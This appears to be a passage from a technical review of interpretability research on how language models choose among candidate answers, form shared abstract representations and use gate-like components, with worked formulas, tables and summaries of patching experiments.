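A spread of output probabilities is weak evidence that a model considered several candidates, because softmax gives every token some probability. If a model completes the Kyoto prompt with "yen" at 90% and "won" at 4%, it may have represented both words earlier. But a single representation of "East Asian currency" that raises both logits could produce the same probabilities.

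To show that a model represents several candidates, a researcher has to find them in the same run, before the selection. Averaging activations across runs can mislead, because if half the runs contain only "yen" and the other half only "won", the average contains both even though no single run did. Once both are found in one run, weakening "yen" before the selection, as described earlier, tests whether "won" can reach the output.

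Even if a model represents several candidates, it may have no separate selection mechanism, since the candidate that adds most to its own logit could win. To test for a mechanism, researchers can change the selecting signal while leaving the candidates alone, which should switch the output from one candidate to another. This signal depends on how well each candidate fits if the model selects by comparison, and marks the candidates to reject if it selects by elimination.

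### Elimination between two names

The clearest example of elimination is Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, which picks "Mary" over the repeated "John" as the indirect object of "gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of their sentences. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. In more detail, the circuit works in three steps:

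1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce a similar signal.
2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this signal. It changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to the first "John".
3. The name movers can copy either name. With "John" inhibited, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

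The inhibition signal identifies the name to avoid mostly by where it first stood in the sentence, and less by the name itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. Reversing only the position information moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model tended to prefer the repeated name, while reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77.

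This is strong evidence for a selection mechanism, because the preference between the names changed while the names in the prompt stayed the same. Each name stays at its own position and the circuit selects between them through attention, so it does not need to gather the candidates into one vector.

The circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, although this can vary between prompts. Removing the three main name mover heads lowered the difference by only about 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. Two other heads suppress the answer by lowering the logit of the name they attend to, which resembles a gate.

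### Finding an item in a long list

A model choosing between two names can find the answer by rejecting one, but in a list of 20 people and the things they love, it has to pick out one item among many. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model does this by combining the item's position, the name in the question and a direct pointer to the item.

The model needs the pointer because of word order. After "Tim loves tea", it can answer "What does Tim love?" by looking for an item whose vector contains information about "Tim". This method fails for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and its vector can't contain information about a later word. The model therefore has to obtain a pointer to "Tim" first and then use it to retrieve the name.

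To check that the patched activation held a pointer rather than the answer itself, the researchers changed the contrast prompt so that its answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original list. Patching just before the retrieval no longer made the model give the contrast answer, as expected if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did make the model give that answer, so the answer itself was present by then.

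They also built a formula for how the three signals combine. The score of item $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places indicated by position, name and pointer. A bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and $\sigma$, $w_L$ and $w_R$ all vary with the place in the list.

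Suppose the answer is item 10, in the middle of a list. The positional term might give it a score of 2.0 and its two neighbours 1.8 each, so item 10 would have a probability of 38% among the three. If the name in the question adds 2.5 to item 10's score, that probability rises to 88%. The positional term narrows the choice to a few adjacent items, and the other signals select one of them.

When fitted to a small Gemma model, the formula predicted the distribution over items with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that put all the probability on the item indicated by position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single peak and keeping the other two terms gave about 0.85. The formula is incomplete because the signals also interact. For example, the pointer weakens the contribution of the name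 when the two indicate nearby items.

Each distribution in the data is an average over 150 interventions, so the bell curve doesn't establish that the model holds several neighbouring candidates at once. The same curve would result if the model settled firmly on one neighbour in each run and the choice varied between runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for several selection signals than for several simultaneous candidates.

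Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the items almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and also weakened the signal from the name. The researchers suggest that this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Choosing among listed options

Multiple-choice questions state all the candidates in the prompt, so the question is how the model compares them. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied 14 open models on 12 benchmarks. He measured how similar the vectors at different token positions are in each layer. If $\tilde{H}$ contains one row per token, with the average row subtracted, the token covariance map is

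$$C = \frac{1}{D}\,\tilde{H}\tilde{H}^{\top}$$

where $D$ is the length of each vector. Each entry of $C$ compares two positions, so a researcher can read off how strongly two options, or an option and the question, vary together.

The effective rank of the map measures how many independent patterns it contains. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along the $i$-th pattern, the effective rank is

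$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four equal shares give a rank of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

In nearly all of the 19,880 combinations of model and prompt, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. Eliasof calls this "compress-then-compare". In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about 11% of the way through the layers, while readouts from intermediate layers gave the correct option most often about 74% of the way through. The effective rank was nearly flat across the layers of an untrained model, and the pattern developed during training.

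The compression does not seem to be specific to choosing. When Eliasof replaced the instruction to select an option with a neutral one to inspect the text, the compressed layers were almost identical. The compression also appeared in open-ended generation without options. The later rise depended more on the candidates. Replacing the options with placeholders of similar length reduced the links between them, but the increase in those links did not differ clearly between selecting and inspecting. The map may therefore show that the model relates the options to one another whether or not it has to choose.

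An intervention gives more direct evidence. Eliasof replaced one option with another of the same token length, ran the new prompt, and copied only the new option's activations into the original run. He then scored the new option's text against the original options. It became the model's top choice in 9.87% of cases (95% confidence interval about 3 to 18%), and its average log-probability per token rose by 3.7 relative to the best original option.

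This rise was about 3.5 larger than the rise with activations from an unrelated option, so the content of the patch mattered. The advantage over patches at other positions was only 0.5 to 0.6, so much of the gain may not depend on the text's place among the options. The score also measures how likely the model is to continue with the option's full text, so ordinary copying could contribute to the gain.

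Eliasof's second intervention kept only the strongest quarter of the patterns near the compressed layers, which weakened the later links between options and lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. Random noise of the same size disturbed those links slightly more, so it is hard to attribute the damage to the specific patterns removed. The effects also spanned a range of layers. The study shows that changing one option's representation can change the later preference, but it doesn't identify the components that compare the options.

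### Planned words in poems

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, although neither word appeared in the prompt.

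When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". The same steering at other positions did not change the final word. These results meet most of the requirements for a candidate set, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both present in the same run, and suppressing "rabbit", the leading candidate, brought out "habit".

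However, few English words rhyme with "grab it", and "habit" is an obvious second choice. A model that looked for another rhyme only after losing "rabbit" might also produce "habit". The experiment also doesn't explain why the model normally chooses "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" might just be stronger. Planned-word features appeared in only about half of the poems examined, so Haiku may use another route for the rest.

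#### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning and tests Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters against it. The standard requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for that word or concept (backward planning).

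For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Its features for "accountant" fed into features for "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases that models had got wrong.

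Most of the effect of the "accountant" features on the logit of "an" passed through intermediate features. Holding all other features fixed made the effect much weaker. This is evidence against the explanation that the "accountant" features mainly raise the logit directly because the two words often occur together.

The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. Their circuits usually contained features for a sound, such as "-ayed", rather than for a complete word. Near the end of the second line, features that signalled the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve this sound. The rhyme acts as a category that narrows the choice of words, and the model can choose the word late.

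The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a sizeable effect, since the best model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without steering, and it is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, and asked the model to finish them. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more easily after them. With steering on during completion, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line. With steering off, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of the lines that had been written with steering.

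A few circuits in the largest model contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word. Hanna and Ameisen see this as an early form of local planning. Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable, but the studies used different models and tests.

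#### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information at the line break with its effect on the poem in three families of open models. Linear probes could predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break in the largest model of each family. To test whether the models used this information, they patched activations from one run into another, using pairs of first lines that ended in near-synonyms, such as "fright" and "fear".

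The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when they patched one position in all layers at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word of the first line lost its influence around layer 30, just as the line break gained influence. The effect of patching the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. In the other models, the rhyme continued to depend on the last word. A probe could decode information at the line break in those models, but that information had almost no effect on the second line.

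Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. Patching all five along the path from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and results varied considerably between pairs.

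Whether a model uses this route may depend as much on its architecture or training as on its size. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, could steer the rhyme at the line break in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. One trained feature in the Gemma model responds to words that rhyme with "night". It was also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the model still needs a rhyme, but not after the second. A similar feature in the Llama model was not active at the line break.

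These patching experiments show where a model stores the rhyme, but not whether it holds several complete words there, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit". A single representation of the sound "-ight" would be enough to steer the line towards "night" or "light".

### Options the model did not choose

If a model compares several options before it answers, its activations might still contain information about the ones it rejected. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for such information in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections in a graph with two correct paths and one decoy. The three paths shared only their fixed start and goal nodes.

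The researchers compressed the activations from the prompt into a discrete code, and did the same for each path. They then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. For prompts the model solved, they compared the correct path it had not used with the decoy:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{I(\text{prompt activations};\ \text{unused correct path})}{I(\text{prompt activations};\ \text{decoy path})}$$

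With ordinary next-token training, the ratio was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for longer ones. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.29 and 1.82. All four ratios are above 1, so the activations contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

The decoy is a useful control because its connections also appear in the prompt. But the ratio doesn't show how much information there was, since even a small amount can give a high ratio if there is almost none about the decoy. The researchers also did not change the activations, so they can't rule out that the model represents both paths as a by-product of working out which nodes connect to the goal, without ever comparing them.

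In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) ran a more demanding test on Gemma-4-31B, a much larger general-purpose model. Each prompt described a small graph with two opening moves, A and B, which led along separate branches to different rewards. The model had to choose the better move. Sion then used an activation recorded just before the answer to try to decode the second state on the branch the model did not choose.

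The probe picked from six labels, and Sion counted it as successful only if it was right for both graphs in a pair that differed on the unchosen branch. Random guessing on each graph would succeed for about 2.8% of pairs. On 293 new pairs, the probe succeeded 2.0% of the time. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but no activations, succeeded 19.5% of the time. The probe failed the test Sion had specified in advance.

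This result does not show that the information was absent, because in further tests the probe could not identify even states that the prompt stated explicitly. The probe had represented each label by its fixed embedding. When Sion instead used the vectors the model had computed when it read the labels, paired accuracy in the development data rose to 0.688.

However, only two states existed at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a decoder could get the answer more simply by identifying the state on the chosen branch and picking the other one. This elimination method reached 0.818, well above the probe. A successful probe for the unchosen state would therefore not have been evidence that the model represented that state separately.

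Sion redesigned the task to block this shortcut. The unchosen branch now split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two prompts in a matched pair differed in which continuation led to the reward, but the labels and the model's choice stayed the same. In the main version, the changed rules came after the words from which Sion took the label vectors, so those vectors were identical in both prompts. A decoder with access only to the labels and the choice had to give the same answer for both prompts, so it could be right at most half the time.

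The probe's accuracy on this task was 0.521, which was not significantly above 0.5 ($p = 0.18$). This time, the probe passed two sensitivity checks. It identified a state on the chosen branch from 12 labels with 0.886 accuracy, and the chosen branch's continuation with 0.756 accuracy. When the changed rules came before the label words, so that the label vectors could differ, its accuracy on the unchosen continuation rose to 0.703.

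Sion originally planned to count only pairs in which both answers were correct, with 25% as the chance level. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two prompts will get both right half the time without any relevant information. In a simulation of such a decoder, the original rule produced a false discovery every time, so Sion changed the measure before collecting the data.

Sion does not treat the result of 0.521 as proof that the model ignored the other branch. The probe may have missed the information, and a larger study would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02.

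The results of Sion and of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are compatible. The small transformers had learned only to find paths, and the unused path was also a correct answer. In Sion's task, the unchosen branch was worse, so keeping its details was less useful once the model had found the better move. Neither study intervened on the unused option. A stronger test would block the chosen path inside the model and check whether the model switches to the alternative found in its activations.

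## Testing for a shared abstract representation

A single representation of the sound "-ight" that could lead a model to either "night" or "light" would be an abstraction. To test for one, a researcher copies a representation from a run on one surface form, such as an English prompt, into a run on a different surface form, and checks whether later steps use it as they would use the representation it replaced.

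*When Meanings Meet* (2026) tests for a shared representation by patching activations from one word-translation prompt into another. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a new word. Suppose the source prompt asks for the English translation of the Spanish "molino", and the target prompt asks for the French translation of some other word. The model should answer "moulin", the French word for mill, if the patched activation contains the concept of a mill, and "mill" if it contains the English word.

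The alternative explanation is that the model has a separate route for each surface form, and these routes merely share some components.

### Shared components can carry different content

One can ask a model for a capital with an instruction, "The capital city of Japan is", or with examples, "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared the two styles in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for attention heads whose output, read with the logit lens, yields words that describe the task, such as "cities". The two styles shared an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads" across 17 tasks.

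This overlap is weak evidence of a shared representation because a head qualified for a style if just one of its top ten words described the task on at least 10% of the prompts. Related tasks also use many of the same heads. One head in layer 16 writes "cities" when the question is about a capital and "companies" when it is about the maker of a product, so listing the active heads would miss this difference.

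To test for a shared representation, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, so that the average reflected the task rather than one particular answer. They then inserted the average as the model processed bare prompts it had got wrong, such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts once the researchers had scaled them up. Averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have this effect when inserted into the same heads. Later steps therefore seem to use the task signal in the same way whether it comes from instructions or examples. The share of the model's performance that depends on this signal ranges from about 10% on some tasks to 90% on others.

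A weak signal can also explain some failures. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes outputs the film's title instead of "Dodge". Strengthening the lexical task heads corrected the model's answers to some of the prompts it had failed.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs have the same outline, with one part for the operation (finding an antonym), one for the operand ("small") and one for the language of the answer. The antonym and size features lead to "say large" features, and features that track the language turn this into "big", "grand" or "大".

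The researchers then edited each part separately:

| Part | Features they replaced | What they inserted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features in the middle layers, at the last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size features in early layers, at the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
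| Language | Language features in the first few layers, at the last token | Features for another language | The original answer in the other language |

The edits to the operation and the operand are the better tests of abstraction. The inserted features came from English prompts, yet the model gave French and Chinese answers. If those features had belonged to an English-only route, we would expect the edits to produce an English word or have no effect.

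The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activation, which ordinary text would not produce. However, the edit began to work at about four times the normal level in all three languages, which suggests that later steps are about equally sensitive to it in each. The graph also doesn't show how the antonym features turn "small" into "large", because this step seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, and the graph holds attention patterns fixed.

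The three circuits overlap only partly. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The "say large" features also often have stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, which depend more on features for saying a word in a particular language. The route is therefore shared at first and becomes language-specific near the output.

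To see how common shared features are, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and recorded which features each version activated. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of features for two versions, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

If a paragraph and its translation each activate 300 features and have 150 in common, their overlap is the 150 shared features divided by the 450 active in either version, or 0.33. Compared with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, translations shared many features in the middle layers and few at the beginning and end. Haiku showed more sharing than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. These figures only count active features, so they indicate where a transplant might work but not whether it would.

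### Verb agreement in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared many more languages on one grammatical task, using six models from five open families. In 24 of their 29 languages, the verb changes with the subject in the forms they tested, as in Spanish "hablo" (I speak) and "habla" (she speaks). In four others the verb doesn't change, and in English it changes only in the third person singular.

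The researchers used prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", adapted to each language. They changed the pronoun, patched one attention head at a time, and measured how far each patch restored the preference for the correct verb ending over the other one. This produced a map for each language with one score per head. They then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

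The maps of conjugating languages were clearly similar. Non-conjugating languages have no second ending to compare, so the researchers used a broader measure, the rise in the logit of the correct form. On this measure, conjugating languages resembled one another more than they resembled non-conjugating ones. The English map became more like those of the conjugating languages when the prompt required the third person singular. This is the study's most informative result, because the language stays the same and only the required grammar changes.

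But the main comparison used the absolute values of the scores, so a head that promotes the correct ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match. The researchers also compared where the most important heads attend, and found an average similarity of 0.93 between conjugating languages for heads that ranked highly in both. That number is less impressive than it looks, because each attention profile has only three entries: the share of attention on the pronoun, on the infinitive, and on everything else. By cosine similarity, a common measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages have a similarity of about 0.98.

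The study also did not transplant anything from one language to another, so a head that is important in both Spanish and German could still encode "plural" differently in each.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) ran this test for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. In both languages, one attention head writes most of the signal for the subject's number at the last position, and a small set of neurons in the final MLPs reads it. Intervening on Spanish sentences with the direction that represents number in English flipped the predicted Spanish verb between singular and plural, so the later neurons respond to the English signal as they do to the Spanish one. The larger study makes it plausible that the same intervention would work in other languages that conjugate verbs, but the head maps alone don't establish this.

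### Function vectors and the format of the prompt

In 2023, two research groups found that language models condense a task into a vector when given examples such as "hot → cold, big → small". Todd and colleagues called theirs a function vector. It is the sum of the outputs of a few influential attention heads, each averaged over many prompts. Inserting the vector into the model can make it perform the task on a prompt without examples. Because function vectors transferred between contexts, researchers often took them to represent the concept itself, such as "antonym".

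Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested for a shared abstract representation in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented seven concepts through open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, the function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts, so the vectors encoded the prompt's format along with the concept.

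The researchers then selected heads by a different criterion. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts, and scored the head highly if its outputs were similar when the prompts shared a concept, whatever their format. The sum of the best heads' outputs is a "concept vector". In every model, at most four of the top 20 heads by this criterion were also in the top 20 by the criterion used for function vectors.

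One test prompt mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty →". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector, in percentage points:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
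| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su", as in French "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vector is much closer to an abstraction, but it had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept. The most abstract representation therefore did not have the strongest effect on behaviour. The researchers don't know whether the concept heads pass information to the function-vector heads or belong to a separate backup circuit.

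These results also limit what the Haiku experiment can show. Its prompts differed in language but all had the same format, so the antonym features might not transfer to a multiple-choice question. Some relations also seem to lack an abstract representation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found concept vectors that stayed stable across formats for "antonym" and "category", but not for "previous" and "next".

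### Rules over arbitrary words

Models may have learned a great deal about particular antonyms in training. Random words remove this advantage. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, such as "cat moon cat, tree lamp tree, door rain". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "door". With the pattern ABB it would be "rain". The model was right 95% of the time, and the researchers describe three steps:

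1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier copy of that word. They pass on the copy's place in the example and little about the word itself. "Cat" and "tree" thus receive the same variable, A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third word of each example and predict that the next variable is A.
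3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has the role A in the unfinished example, and copy "door" to the output.

To separate variables from words, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example:

| | Example | Unfinished | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cat moon cat | door rain | ABA | door |
| Contrast | moon cat cat | rain door | ABB | door |

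Both prompts have the same answer, and their examples end in the same word. If a patch from the contrast prompt carried either of those words, the model would still answer "door". If it carried the variable B, the model should apply B to the original prompt and shift towards "rain". Patching the heads of the first two steps caused this shift. For the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words, which showed that these heads carry the word itself.

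The model also depends on these heads. Removing the most important heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result.

The symbolic induction heads are distinct from the ordinary induction heads that copy repeated sequences. The scores for these two roles had a correlation of only 0.13, while the scores for symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads had a correlation of 0.82. In this task, a function vector may therefore be the output of the step that predicts the next variable. The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the heads in the first two steps still contain some information about the particular words.

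### Latent concepts in lists of examples

A list of examples can also leave an intermediate step unstated. After "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", a model should answer "Ottawa", and it may do so by first identifying the country. Its representation of Canada would then be a latent state, and an abstraction too if the model uses the same representation for other kinds of question.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-27B by patching activations between two quite different tasks. The source prompts matched universities with the calling codes of their countries, and the target prompts matched cities with capitals. The researchers patched two attention heads in layer 24 at the last position. If the tasks share a representation of the country, patching from a source prompt about Canada should make the model answer "Ottawa",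 which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

After the patch, the capital of the source country became the model's top answer in more than 40% of cases and reached the top ten in at least 73%. Before the patch, the capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Neither a transplanted calling code nor a route that works only for universities could explain this result.

These results come from prompts with 20 examples. With only two examples, the same patch had little effect, although the heads' outputs already distinguished between countries to some extent. A model may therefore have the beginnings of an abstract representation before it makes much use of it. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had a weaker and noisier form of the mechanism.

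An abstraction can also be a quantity, such as the number a model has to add. Researchers trained two-layer transformers on lists such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where the model has to add 4 and answer "6". They averaged the second attention layer's output for each number the model had to add. The averages lay in numerical order along a nearly straight line, with more than 99.9% of their variation in one direction. Mixing two of these vectors made the model add an intermediate number. For instance, equal parts of the vectors for adding 1 and adding 7 should make it add 4.

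### The right category with the wrong answer

Abstract steps can also contribute to mistakes. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, put irrelevant sentences before factual questions. One prompt began "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" and then asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*. Llama-3 8B answered "Japanese" instead of "French". The answer is a language, as the question requires, but the model has combined that category with the car's country of origin.

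Adding an irrelevant sentence changed 38.3% of the model's answers but lowered accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%. The researchers also examined 500 candidate answers, from several models, that became likely only after an irrelevant sentence was added. Of these, 71% fitted the expected category and drew on a recognisable property of that sentence. The same process can produce a correct answer by accident. If the sentence had been about a French car, for example, the model could have said "French" without using any knowledge of the film.

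The logit lens showed category words such as "languages" at the last position before specific answers overtook them. Activation patching revealed two competing routes. The model began to process the subject of the question around layer 8, while information from the irrelevant sentence reached the last position from layer 17 onwards. Both routes were present regardless of which answer the model gave, and layers 17 to 24 largely determined that answer.

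To test this, the researchers blocked attention to the irrelevant sentence in layers 17 and 24. Among 1,000 cases in which that sentence had determined the answer, 465 switched to an answer based on the question. The average probability of the misleading answer fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when they blocked attention in two random layers. In the opposite test, they blocked attention to the question in cases where it had determined the answer, and 225 of 1,000 switched to the misleading answer.

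The evidence for the competition is therefore causal, but the evidence that the category comes first is only a readout, because the researchers did not replace "languages" with another category to see whether the answer changed to match. An early category step is more plausible given the lexical task heads, which write words such as "cities" in the middle layers of a closely related Llama model. Transplanting the outputs of those heads affects the answer.

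### Could separate routes merely overlap?

The transplant test is convincing only if it gives a negative result when a model relies on surface-specific routes. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, created such cases by training small transformers on the ABA and ABB patterns. In one version, half of the training words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A model could then learn each word's role without comparing words.

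The researchers computed the average activation at the third word for each rule. In new prompts, they subtracted the average for the correct rule and added the average for the other. This flipped 98% of the answers to those of the other rule when words could take either role, but almost none when every word had a fixed role. Models in both settings were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts.

A low flip rate could also mean that the intervention missed the relevant activation. But models with fixed roles and a vocabulary of only 100 words failed when the researchers reversed the roles, as we would expect if they relied on the words themselves. More varied training data changed the route. With 100 words that could take either role, the flip rate was 5% for models trained on two rules and 95% for models trained on ten. The flip rate also rose sharply when models with small vocabularies trained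 for much longer. These models developed only the first of the three steps in Llama-3-70B, so studying them doesn't explain how the other two arise.

The order may be different in ordinary language. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 small began to distinguish verbs like "give" from verbs like "go" about 50 training steps before it distinguished individual verbs within those classes. They measured only the model's predictions, so the result doesn't show that the verbs in a class share a representation.

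The strongest evidence against the rival explanation comes from transplants in which it predicts a different outcome:

| Transplant | If separate routes merely overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English synonym features into French and Chinese prompts | No change, or an English word | A synonym in the prompt's language |
| English direction for number into Spanish sentences | No consistent change in the verb | The verb's number flips |
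| Variable from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt | The answer stays the same | The model moves towards the other word |
| Country from a calling-code prompt into a capital prompt | No change, or a calling code | The matching capital comes first in over 40% of cases |

The maps of heads in 29 languages, the 73% overlap between prompt styles and the early appearance of "languages" in the logit lens do not rule out the rival explanation. Even a successful transplant shows only that the routes share a step where the intervention was made. Earlier and later steps can still depend on the surface form, as the last steps of Haiku's antonym circuit do.

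## Testing for a switch that controls another computation

A gate controls another computation without supplying the answer's content, but a component that looks like a gate may just add evidence for an answer. In the Kyoto example, turning off either kind of component can remove "yen", so a researcher has to vary the component separately from the content it may control.

### The two-by-two test

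Suppose a model answers "yen" for Kyoto and "unknown" for an invented town, and one of its components responds to familiar place names. The researcher runs each prompt twice, once with the component's activation from the Kyoto run and once with its activation from the other run. Let $g$ be 1 when the component is in its "familiar" state and $c$ be 1 when the prompt contains Kyoto. The outcome $y(g,c)$ is the logit of "yen" minus the logit of "unknown". The interaction is

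$$I = y(1,1) - y(1,0) - y(0,1) + y(0,0)$$

It measures how much more the component changes the outcome when the content is present than when it is absent. Here are invented numbers for the two explanations:

| Explanation | $y(0,0)$: neither | $y(1,0)$: component only | $y(0,1)$: content only | $y(1,1)$: both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The component adds evidence | −6 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
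| The component is a gate | −6 | −6 | −6 | 1 | 7 |

If the researcher's only test were to turn the component off in the Kyoto run, "yen" would lose to "unknown" under both explanations. The other two runs are needed to tell the explanations apart, because a component that adds evidence raises the outcome by 3 with or without Kyoto, whereas a gate has no effect without Kyoto because it has nothing to let through.

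It is safer to calculate the interaction from logits than from probabilities, because softmax distorts the size of effects, as described earlier. If "yen" and "unknown" were the only candidates, the additive component would give "yen" probabilities of 0.2%, 4.7%, 11.9% and 73.1% in the four runs. Softmax therefore produces an apparent interaction of 57 percentage points, not far from the gate's 73. If the same additive effects started from −1 instead of −6, the apparent interaction would be −57 points.

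The test also distinguishes the AND, OR and ADDER gates. When both inputs favour the answer, an AND gate has a positive interaction, an OR gate has a negative one, and an ADDER gate has none. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that patching in only one direction can miss inputs to AND or OR gates, as in the earlier example with heads A and B. This happens because each direction covers only part of the two-by-two table.

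A positive interaction is not enough to identify a gate. "Texas" and "capital" may interact strongly because a model uses both to produce "Austin", but neither is a gate. Replacing Texas with California changes the answer to "Sacramento", so Texas supplies content. The formula also treats $g$ and $c$ alike, so it can't show which one is the gate. The researcher therefore needs the earlier swap as well, in which inserting the gate's state from a Warsaw prompt should leave the answer "yen" unchanged.

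### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found a likely example of such a familiarity signal in Haiku. They prompted it for the sport played by Michael Batkin, whose name was unfamiliar to the model. When Haiku continued a text about him, its output was "pickleball", a guess. When it responded as an assistant, its output was an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of him.

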